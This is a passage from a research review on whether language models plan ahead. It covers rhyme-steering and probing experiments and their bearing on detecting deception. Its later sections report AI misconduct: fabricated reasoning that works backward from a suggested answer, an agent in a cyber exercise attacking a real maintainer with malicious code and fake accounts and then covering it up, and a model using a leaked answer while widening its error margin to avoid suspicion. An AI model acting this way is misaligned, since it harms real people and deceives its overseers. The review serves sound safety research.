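In *Back to the Future*, Upadhye and Futrell (2025) analysed a different kind of slip, in which people said a wrong word and then corrected it. They found 773 examples in recorded conversations, such as "you simply have to take accumulate your sick leave", and compared each wrong word with about 14,000 other words the person could have said. The wrong words tended to be common, similar to the intended word and likely given the preceding words. With those factors held constant, words that fitted the rest of the sentence well were less likely to appear as errors.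 The researchers suggest that the preceding words draw speakers towards easy choices, while their plans for the rest of the sentence favour the right one.

The last result has a simpler explanation. The speaker said "your sick leave" after changing "take" to "accumulate", which may be why the ending fits "accumulate" better. A wrong word that suited the rest of the sentence would also be less likely to need correcting, and so less likely to enter the collection.

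Early intrusions have a direct counterpart in language models, which give every token a probability at every step. If a model has prepared "bicycle", the word might become more likely right after "ride", before the article. Hanna and Ameisen produced something similar when they boosted noun features in children's stories and the models wrote the nouns without "a" or "an". Word association could also raise the noun's probability early in ordinary text, so this test would also need a same-words control.

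Counting such errors in finished text would be less reliable. Once a model has written "bicycle" too early, the word is part of the context and can cause a second "bicycle" by making it more likely.

### Predicting a word from what comes after it

People tend to say a word more quickly when it is predictable from the words before it or from the words after it. Researchers call the second kind backward predictability. In an example from Upadhye and Futrell, "It's not against the law to" could lead to almost any verb, but "alligators through the mail" makes "send" easy to guess. If speakers shorten "send" before they have said "mail", they may already be preparing the later words. One proposal is that they hurry through a word when the next one is ready. They might also stretch a word to gain time when the next one isn't ready.

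Backward predictability ignores what the speaker has already said. In "I went to the post office to send packages through the mail", the ending also points to "send", but the opening had already made it likely. Upadhye and Futrell therefore propose another measure, conditional pointwise mutual information:

log p(word | past, future) − log p(word | past)

This measures how much the later words reveal about a word when the earlier ones are already known. Suppose "send" has a probability of 0.01 after "It's not against the law to" and 0.4 once the rest of the sentence is known. The measure is then log₂(0.4/0.01), or 5.3 bits. In the post-office sentence, the probability might rise only from 0.5 to 0.8, which gives 0.7 bits.

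The researchers estimated all these probabilities with one small GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of conversations. Forward and backward predictability overlap so much that it can be hard to separate them in a regression. In Upadhye and Futrell's *Examining Future Context Predictability Effects in Word-form Variation and Word Choice*, a regression with both measures reversed the usual effect, so that words predictable from earlier words seemed to take longer to say. For the comparison with mutual information, the researchers therefore subtracted forward from backward predictability on a logarithmic scale.

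The table shows how much each measure improved the log-likelihood, a score of how well a statistical model fits the data. Scores can't be compared across rows because the two data sets differ greatly in size.

| What the researchers predicted | Adding backward predictability | Adding mutual information | Adding both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of 435,795 words | 3,363 | 1,857 | 3,485 |
| The wrong word in 773 slips | 13.8 | 20.7 | 21.5 |

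Speakers' words were shorter in duration when backward predictability or mutual information was higher. Backward predictability explained duration better, though mutual information added a little. Mutual information better explained which wrong word people said, and adding backward predictability did not significantly improve that explanation. Upadhye and Futrell speculate that duration combines several levels of planning, while the choice of a word depends more on its particular context.

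Neither result shows which came first, the plan for the ending or the choice of the word. Mutual information has the same value when the formula is turned round:

log p(future | past, word) − log p(future | past)

In this form, the measure is how much "send" raises the probability of "alligators through the mail". A speaker who chose "send" and only then thought of the mail could produce the same value as one who had planned the whole sentence. Upadhye and Futrell acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction.

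The evidence that people plan comes from the durations of their spoken words, which are separate from the text. Even these durations have another possible explanation, since people may have learned to say "send" quickly by using it often in familiar phrases.

A language model's text has no durations, so backward predictability is much weaker evidence of planning in a model than in a speaker. A model might pick "send" at random and then write "through the mail" because "send" makes that phrase likely. The sentence would have high backward predictability and high mutual information, even though the model hadn't planned the phrase when it wrote "send". The brain recordings have the same problem, because correlations within the text could look like prediction.

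To find out whether "mail" influenced the choice of "send", researchers would have to change the model's representation of "mail" before the model produces the verb and see whether "send" becomes more or less likely. Probing the hidden states would not be enough, because a probe may only be predicting the ending from the opening.

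## Rhyming couplets and the causal test for a plan

Rhyming couplets let researchers try to change a later word before the model writes it. In an example that several research groups have used, the model reads "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to add a rhyming line. The first line determines the sound at the end of the second, and the model has to write several other words before it gets there. In the "an accountant" tests, only the article came before the planned word.

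### What planning and improvisation predict

An improvising model would write something about the carrot or the man, look back at "grab it" when the line was nearly finished, and use any rhyming word that fitted. A planning model would have a word such as "rabbit" ready at the start of the line and write towards it. Either could produce a good couplet, so the finished lines alone don't show which strategy the model used. But the two strategies should give different results in tests on the words between "grab it" and the rhyme.

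| Test | Improvisation | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" at the line break | The second line stays the same | The ending changes, and the words before it change to suit the new ending |
| Suppress "rabbit" just before the last word | Only the last word changes | Only the last word changes |
| Remove the first line and the last word, then ask for an ending | The remaining words favour no particular rhyme | The remaining words favour the original rhyme |

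It also matters whether the model plans a word or only a sound. A hidden state that carries the sound of "grab it" may just record what the model has read, since the phrase is in the prompt, whereas the model has to come up with "rabbit" itself. But the model may associate carrots with rabbits regardless of the rhyme, so word association is again a possible explanation.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude

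Maar and colleagues describe the best-known experiment of this kind, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the carrot couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Sparse features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.

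This result satisfies both conditions for a plan. Removing the representation of "rabbit" changed the ending, and Haiku also replaced "like a starving", which suits a rabbit, with "a powerful", which suits a habit. Association with carrots may have helped activate "rabbit", but it can't explain why "habit" was active too.

Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line that ended in "fall", it wrote that the world was "wet and green". The words before "green" lead up to it naturally, but "green" does not rhyme with "fall". This shows that Haiku can write towards a word it has been given, even when that word breaks the rhyme, but not that it had chosen a word of its own in those poems.

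*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the intervention worked only at the line-break token. It also points out that Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have improvised the rest, or the researchers' tools may have missed the features. Outside researchers cannot check which explanation is right, because Anthropic has not released the model.

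Anthropic has since repeated the test on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The reward was higher when the rebuilt state was closer to the original. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

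The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a hidden state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's own hidden state at the line break. When this change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt hidden state was inaccurate. The edited line also shows little sign of backward planning. It differs from the original only in its last two words, and "ferocious" gives the reader little reason to expect a mouse.

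Opus 4.6 normally completed the couplet with exactly the line Haiku had written. That line had been public since 2025, so Opus may have learned it from its training data. "Rabbit" would then be active at the line break because the model had memorized the line. New couplets would avoid this problem, and they matter more for newer models, whose training data is more likely to include descriptions of the original experiment.

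### Rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night", and had Claude write 105 first lines for each group.

One of their tests involves no intervention. Given a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", a model might add "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers then removed the first line and the word "trick", and had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every" again. This fragment doesn't specify a rhyme with "brick". If the model still chooses words with that sound unusually often, the earlier words in the line must make them more likely.

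The baseline was the average share of endings that fell into each of the other nine groups. If 12% of the new endings rhymed with "brick" and the other groups averaged 2% each, the words in between would be making the original rhyme more likely. Common sounds such as "-ight" do not distort the average, because every group serves in turn as the original rhyme. All 23 models scored above the baseline, including those with 1 billion parameters.

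Topic could produce some of this effect. First lines that end in "night" are often about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may well end in "light" even if rhyme played no part. The words that favour the rhyme may also come right at the end of the line. A model that writes "in the" just before "night" has prepared for its ending only two words ahead.

The researchers also steered the models from one rhyme to another. They built the steering vectors as they did for "heart" and "eye", but from the last words of first lines in each rhyme group. They then added these vectors at the last word of new first lines. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

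Except for two base models that already rhymed poorly, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. When the researchers repeated the test with the first line and last word removed, the steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as much as ordinary lines favoured their own. The first line was still about a bird when the models were steered, which makes topic a weaker explanation. It remains possible, though, because words like "night", "light" and "bright" have related meanings, and the average of their hidden states may carry those meanings as well as the sound.

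Steering at the last word may also be equivalent to changing that word in the input. If steering makes the hidden state at "wing" resemble the one at "night", attention at any later position can retrieve the sound of "night" from it, so the model need not have prepared a rhyme before starting the line. The change from "where true joy will" to "bathed in a golden" shows that the sound affects words before the rhyme, but not that the model had already selected "light".

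To test whether models plan a particular word, Maar and colleagues steered two models between "night" and "light" after a first line that ended in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so planning only the rhyme sound would not favor either one. Steering changed how often the chosen word appeared by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers used only one prompt for this test, and the effect was smaller than when they steered the rhyme sound. They suggest that planning a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

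### Where a model keeps the rhyme

Haiku's plan was at the line break, but Maar and colleagues could steer most of their models only at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui reached the same conclusion about Gemma 3 with different methods. They also tested the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, up to 70 billion parameters.

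They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from hidden states, then tested them on another 200. For the largest models in all three families, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than one token later. In Gemma-3, this difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. The same kind of probe failed at that distance on ordinary text, so the result for couplets does not reflect a general ability to predict words that far ahead. But a couplet's prompt contains the sound its ending must match, and a probe that detects only that sound can rule out most words.

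Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models use this information. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the hidden state at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

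These pairs do the opposite of a same-words control by keeping the message nearly the same while changing the sound, so topic cannot easily explain a switch to the new rhyme. The table shows how often the rhyme switched when the researchers replaced the hidden states at one position in every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 27 billion parameters | 85% | 67% |
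| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion parameters | 75% | 2% |

Replacing a single layer at the line break was almost as effective in Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, the 33rd of 62, the replacement redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had no clear effect in any other model, even those whose hidden states at the line break carried the rhyme. The other models apparently retrieve the sound from the last word of the first line when it is needed.

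In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the hidden state at the last word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, where replacing the one at the line break began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy most of the information from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied, the rhyme switched in 57% of completions, while changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. They also replaced the hidden state at the last word with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the new rhyme more than occasionally, so disturbing the model is not enough to switch the rhyme reliably.

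This is careful evidence about where the model stores the rhyme sound, but it does not settle whether the model plans. Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme at the end of the line, and a model that improvised until the last word would also switch rhymes if "fear" replaced "fright". The model could also move the sound to the line break to store it for later, without choosing a word in advance. Their prompts also supplied the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which left fewer words that a plan could affect.

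Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 doesn't depend on the line break either. They prevented the 27-billion-parameter model from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed badly when both were blocked, but it still rhymed well when only one was, and its second lines still favoured the rhyme, though somewhat less than usual. The line break can therefore redirect the rhyme in this model, but the model can rhyme well without attending to it.

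The researchers also traced how the rhyme sound reaches the second line in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line from every word of the second. In four couplets, they copied only the output of these heads from a steered run into an ordinary one. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's choice between continuations such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The heads make a significant difference only at certain words, usually towards the end of the second line.

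### Whether the new wording suits the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen found a similarly late process in Qwen-3. The model starts the second line with little planning. A few words before the line ends, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active. These make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring features for its rhyme into the second. Boosting the end-of-line signal near the start of the second line made most models rhyme more than two words early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

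To test for a plan, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from a couplet with another rhyme. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is fairly good, since the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. The second line's words before the rhyme also changed, and by more than they did when the researchers only had the model choose words at random according to their probabilities.

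Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words changed by steering made the new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the models complete each line while steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme equally often after either version, so the new wording had not helped. This suggests that the models had planned forward, but it shows little sign of planning backward.

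Without steering, the model completed the original wording with the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time, but the steered wording only about 60% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence for backward planning than it seems, because the researchers had included only couplets in which the model rhymed correctly, which almost guaranteed a score near 100% for the original wording.

Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models and concluded that they do plan backward. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the model's context, so the model could get the rhyme from it at the last moment, however little the preceding words suggested it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words leading up to the rhyme could suggest it. Their test can detect a slight preference for the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen's shows whether that preference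 makes a difference when the first line already supplies the sound.

Qwen-3 did show signs of planning for a particular word in some couplets. For instance, a feature that promotes "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen collected such features and boosted them while the model continued fragments of simple children's stories, which gave it no reason to plan for that word. They checked whether the continuation contained the word and made sense, and whether the model had adapted the preceding words to suit the word.

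The 14-billion-parameter model met all three requirements in about 10% of cases, and smaller models did worse. In one success, a story about a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" changed so that she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting "dream" produced "recurring dream" and "American dream". The model may have stored these common phrases whole, so the test cannot rule out the explanation that Hanna and Ameisen considered for "an accountant". They suggest themselves that the models may be promoting familiar phrases that end in the chosen word.

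### A small model that plans in some programs

Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found no feature that both represented a later word and, when suppressed, changed the next word, the ending and at least one word in between. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined information about the rhyme's sound with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab it".

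Jacopin's results for the same model fit this description. The prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its final word, which was supposed to rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed features for that sound and injected one for "around". Doing this at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%, but doing it at any earlier token had almost no effect.

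Jacopin first presented this as a replication of the result for Haiku, because the effect was again confined to one position. A July 2026 revision corrects that claim and reports that interventions at the line break have no effect in Gemma 2 2B or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Interventions work only at the position where the model picks the rhyming word. No words remain before the rhyme at that point, so an improvising model would respond in the same way.

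The same small model did appear to plan when writing some programs. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested it on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python labels 1 because it counts from 0. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

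The researchers also tested an earlier version of the model, before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On one of the tasks it failed, it was preparing two formulas, one of them wrong. Suppressing a feature for the wrong formula led it to the correct answer. They conclude that the later training improves the choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan. Maar and colleagues similarly found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on measures of planning, but that the base versions planned too.

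### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study requires before it calls something a plan.

| Study | What it requires | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Early hidden states affect the ending, and the words in between make that ending more likely | All 23 models plan |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing a hidden state redirects the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B uses the line break |
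| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Suppressing a feature for the later word changes the next word, a word in between and the ending | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of the later word causes the ending and makes the words before it suit that ending | Qwen-3 plans forward, with little backward planning |

A model could pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail the other three if it carried the sound of "brick" through the second line and that sound influenced the last few words. It would not use the line break, it would have no feature for "trick" at the start of the line, and the wording of its second line would make little difference once it attended back to "brick".

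Results also depend on the model. Researchers gave Haiku and Gemma-2-2B the same carrot prompt and applied similar criteria, so the contrast between "rabbit" and "crunchy habit" probably reflects a real difference in how the two models work. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters uses it and Llama-3 with 70 billion does not. When two groups tested the same position in the same model, as with the line break in Gemma 3, their results agreed.

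Jacopin tried six other ways of redirecting rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, including activation patching and averaged steering vectors, and none produced the intended word. Maar and colleagues made averaged vectors work in small models by adding them at the last word of the first line and targeting a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. A failed intervention may therefore have been applied in the wrong place or aimed at the wrong target, so it doesn't by itself show that the model had no plan.

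Most of these results do not meet the backward-planning condition. The clearest one that does is Haiku's switch from "a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit", but it rests on a few examples from a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Maar and colleagues' unsteered test meets the condition more weakly, because it shows that the words in between favour a sound but not that the model had chosen a word. The 10% of successful stories also meet it, if we accept phrases as short as "in the night". The 13 programs meet a looser standard, because the criteria required the words in between to change but did not separately test whether the original words suited the ending.

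### What steering can show about an unsteered model

Adding "green" to Haiku's hidden states shows what the model does with "green" once it is there, but not whether Haiku would have formed such a plan by itself. Ma and Rui raise the same doubt about their main result, noting that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when researchers insert it. Their doubt is reasonable because Gemma 3 still rhymes well when it cannot attend to the line break.

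Suppressing a feature is better evidence, because removing it only matters if it was already active. But researchers often do more than remove it. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and the new ones by 7. The negative multiplier pushes the hidden state past the point where the original features are absent. A model may never reach such states in ordinary use, and it may respond to them in unusual ways.

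*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* shows how often this can spoil a test. The researchers could not classify 36 of their 60 programming tasks as either planning or improvisation. In some of these cases, suppressing a feature made the model produce nonsense, including one long run of the word "the". The later word disappeared from the output, as it should if the model had been planning it, but the rest of the coherent text disappeared too.

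One remedy is to check whether the model's ordinary activity matches the effects of steering. Maar and colleagues found a feature in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that responds to words that rhyme with "night". In 100 couplets with that rhyme, the feature was also systematically active at the line break after the first line, when the model still had to produce the rhyme, but not at the line break after the second line. A similar feature in a Llama model was no more active at the line break than on unrelated words. Gemma 2 responds to steering at the line break but the Llama model does not, so the two kinds of evidence agree in this case.

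Another check is to change the intermediate word by hand. Maar and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 how many keys remain if there were 7 and 4 were lost. It should answer "there are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. The change of verb might have caused the change of number. To test this, they supplied the word "is" without steering the model, and it never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number directly, as it would if the model uses one representation of the answer to choose both words. However, this was the most striking example. Across all the questions, steering changed the number in 9% of cases in one direction and in none in the other.

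## From planned words to goals and deception

Having "rabbit" ready at the start of a line of verse is harmless, but a model might prepare a lie in the same way. Hanna and Ameisen note that researchers have caught models scheming, or working towards secret goals, by reading their chains of thought. This method would not work if a model kept its plan in its hidden states.

The argument that connects planned words to deception goes like this:

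- To deceive someone over a long conversation or task, a model needs some representation of a later outcome, such as a buyer who never learns about a fault.
- The model can keep that representation in its hidden states without writing it down.
- Tests of anticipation can find hidden representations of what comes later, and show whether they shape the text in between.
- Such tests can therefore help to detect deception.

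The experiments on articles and rhymes show that these tests can work for single words and sounds. Whether they can detect deception depends on how closely deception resembles those tasks.

### Deception without foresight

An orchid that looks like a female wasp deceives male wasps without representing anything. A language model could also mislead people through a learned habit. Suppose human raters preferred answers that included "I have double-checked this". Training on their ratings would make the phrase more common whether or not the model had checked anything. Users would then trust its answers too much, even if no hidden state in the model represented that misplaced trust.

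Habits work best in familiar situations. If a model is selling a bicycle with a faulty frame and the buyer asks unexpected questions, each answer has to hide the fault and agree with the earlier answers, which is harder to do by habit. But the model could still improvise by denying the fault when first asked, then rereading its denial to keep later answers consistent. The case for foresight is strongest when the deception begins before the first false statement, for example if the model keeps the conversation on the brakes so that the buyer never asks about the frame.

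### Why a planned word is not a goal

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model wrote "habit" rather than producing "rabbit" another way. The line still rhymed, so the rhyme behaved more like a goal than the planned word did. Even the rhyme is a weak example of a goal, because "grab it" was still in the prompt and "habit" was already active as an alternative.

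A model with a goal should try another approach when one is blocked. A seller who wants to hide a cracked frame might say that the frame is sound, talk about the brakes or discourage an inspection. These approaches have few words in common, so a probe for the word "sound" would detect only the first approach and miss the goal behind all three. Hanna and Ameisen suggest finding a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, and then tracing what caused it. They note that little research has done this.

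A model could also pursue a goal without looking ahead. If its hidden states always encoded something like "the buyer must not find out", it could favour next tokens that served that goal without representing any later sentence. A test for planned words would not detect the goal.

Defenders of the argument can reply that many schemes need preparation, and that preparing something in text means choosing early words to set up later ones. If a model could do this only by writing its plan down, such schemes would be hard to hide. On this view, some kinds of deception require lookahead, but finding lookahead in a model doesn't show that the model is inclined to deceive.

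### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues found a case closer to deception than a rhyme. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 is 4. The cosine is about 0.76, which gives 3. The researchers traced the steps and found that Haiku got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Anthropic describes this as catching the model in the act of making up its reasoning.

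The later result shaped an earlier step, much as a planned rhyme shapes the words before it. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* makes the same comparison. When a model writes reasoning to justify an answer someone has suggested, Maar and colleagues count this as both forward and backward planning. Unlike "a starving rabbit", the made-up step is also misleading, because the user would take it as an independent check.

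However, the 4 was in the prompt, so Haiku did not have to come up with the outcome. Nothing in the example shows that Haiku represented what the user would believe. It may have learned to agree with users instead.

Models can also justify an answer that nobody has suggested. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and yes again when the order of the films was reversed. The model gave reasons for both answers, although they cannot both be right.

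A suggested answer could also influence the reasoning without fixing its conclusion. The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that a hint can nudge the model at each step. The model may leave the hint out of its reasoning because the written steps are only a summary. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that reasoning often counted as faithful by other measures even though it did not mention a hint that had affected the answer. In some models, this happened in more than half of the cases.

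Researchers could separate these explanations by changing a step by hand. If they replaced Haiku's 0.8 with 0.5, a model that was nudged should continue to 2.5 and answer 2. A model committed to 4 should correct the cosine, make a new mistake or find another way to reach 4. This would also be a small test of whether the suggested answer behaves like a goal.

### Answers settled before the reasoning ends

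Most tests of hidden planning exclude written reasoning, so they may miss how today's models plan long tasks. But written reasoning may not show when the model reached its conclusion, and several recent studies have looked for that conclusion in hidden states or output probabilities during the reasoning.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of each answer after every reasoning step. The models' guesses usually changed at first and then settled on one answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping the reasoning at this point shortened it by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

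How early probes can identify a model's final answer depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared probes with a monitor that read only the written reasoning. On easier questions, the probes could identify the answer almost from the start, long before the monitor could. On harder ones, the probes and the monitor improved at a similar rate, which suggests that the model needed the written steps to find the answer.

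Some choices are detectable before the model writes any reasoning:

- Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, conclude from probes and steering that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer first.
- Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes at the same stage to predict whether a model would go on to justify a hinted answer.
- Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a model would use an external tool. Steering reversed this decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

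A probe can also appear to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word. As a model compares several options, it writes their names, and just before each name its hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) therefore trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the next option the model would mention and one to predict its final answer.

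The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several named candidates and tested the probes just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. The probes identified the next name 97% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. They identified the final answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. The researchers also replaced the hidden state before one name with the one from before another name. This switched the next name in 70% of cases but changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing.

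The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The probe could detect the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues cannot say why the result reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all differed.

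These studies support the claim that hidden states can contain a conclusion before it appears in the text. Even a genuine early commitment of this kind is not deception, just as a student who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 and writes out the steps anyway is not lying. The results on hard questions are somewhat reassuring, because a complicated scheme might also need written steps. But keeping a fault secret may not require difficult reasoning, so a model might hide that intention more easily than it could solve a hard problem without written steps.

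### What small models can say about large ones

Hanna and Ameisen call hidden planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters "nascent". Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the largest model. They found little of the complex planning that would raise concerns about scheming, but they recommend monitoring the ability as models grow because it improved with size.

This is weak evidence that much larger current models lack the ability. The trend suggests that larger models plan more, and reinforcement learning may add to the pressure to plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6, but they did not test for goals. Hanna and Ameisen could not study the behaviour closest to deception, reasoning backwards from a suggested answer, because Qwen-3 models of this size struggle with such complex tasks.

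Positive results are more likely to carry over to larger models. Hanna and Ameisen note that the mechanism for answering questions in several steps looks similar in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and in the much larger Claude. If a small model can prepare "accountant" before it writes "an", a larger one probably can too. But we can't infer from this how far ahead the larger model plans or whether it can keep representing an outcome throughout a long task.

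### A model that called its targets simulated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access and its usual cyber safeguards were off. It took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

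The Record reports that after someone publicly identified the malicious code, the model tried to remove the evidence, claimed that it had included the code by accident and arranged more fake endorsements. In its written reasoning, it planned to time the endorsements so that they would look independent. This persistence is closer to pursuing a goal than anything in the rhyme experiments, and because the plan was in the text, nobody needed a probe to find it.

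In the same reasoning, Mythos 5 misdescribed the people involved, calling them "personas" and treating them as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers restarted the task in a safe simulation from just before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, showing that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

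Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. The most common was that a file written for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, in which case the attack would have been acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

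This resembles the cosine example, where Haiku's reasoning led to the answer it already had. But the AISI researchers analysed written reasoning and answers to questions, not hidden states, so they could not tell whether Mythos 5 had settled on "simulated" before it considered the evidence. It may have lied about the maintainer, or it may have reasoned badly without representing the truth at that moment. Either would be a problem for anyone monitoring the text. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the reasoning made it look acceptable.

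*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that accidentally saw answers it was not allowed to use. It submitted a leaked value but widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Internal features related to avoiding suspicion and to strategic manipulation were active at the time. Anthropic did not observe this behaviour in the final version, and is fairly confident that the early version was trying to complete its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. The active features do not show whether the model had prepared the deception in advance.

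### A matched test of honest and misleading purposes

A test for prepared deception could compare two conversations with the same facts and words but different purposes. Suppose a model is selling a bicycle with new tyres, good brakes and a cracked frame. In one version, its instructions say, "The buyer should learn about the crack, and the mechanic should not." The other version swaps "buyer" and "mechanic". When the buyer asks about the bicycle, the model has an honest purpose in the first version and a misleading one in the second. The purposes are reversed when the mechanic asks. Neither the word order nor the listener's identity alone is enough to predict whether the model will mislead.

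The researchers would start the model's reply with the same truthful opening, such as "Thanks for asking. The tyres are new and the brakes work well." They would not let the model reason in writing first, and they would measure its hidden states at the end of the opening, before it has mentioned the frame.

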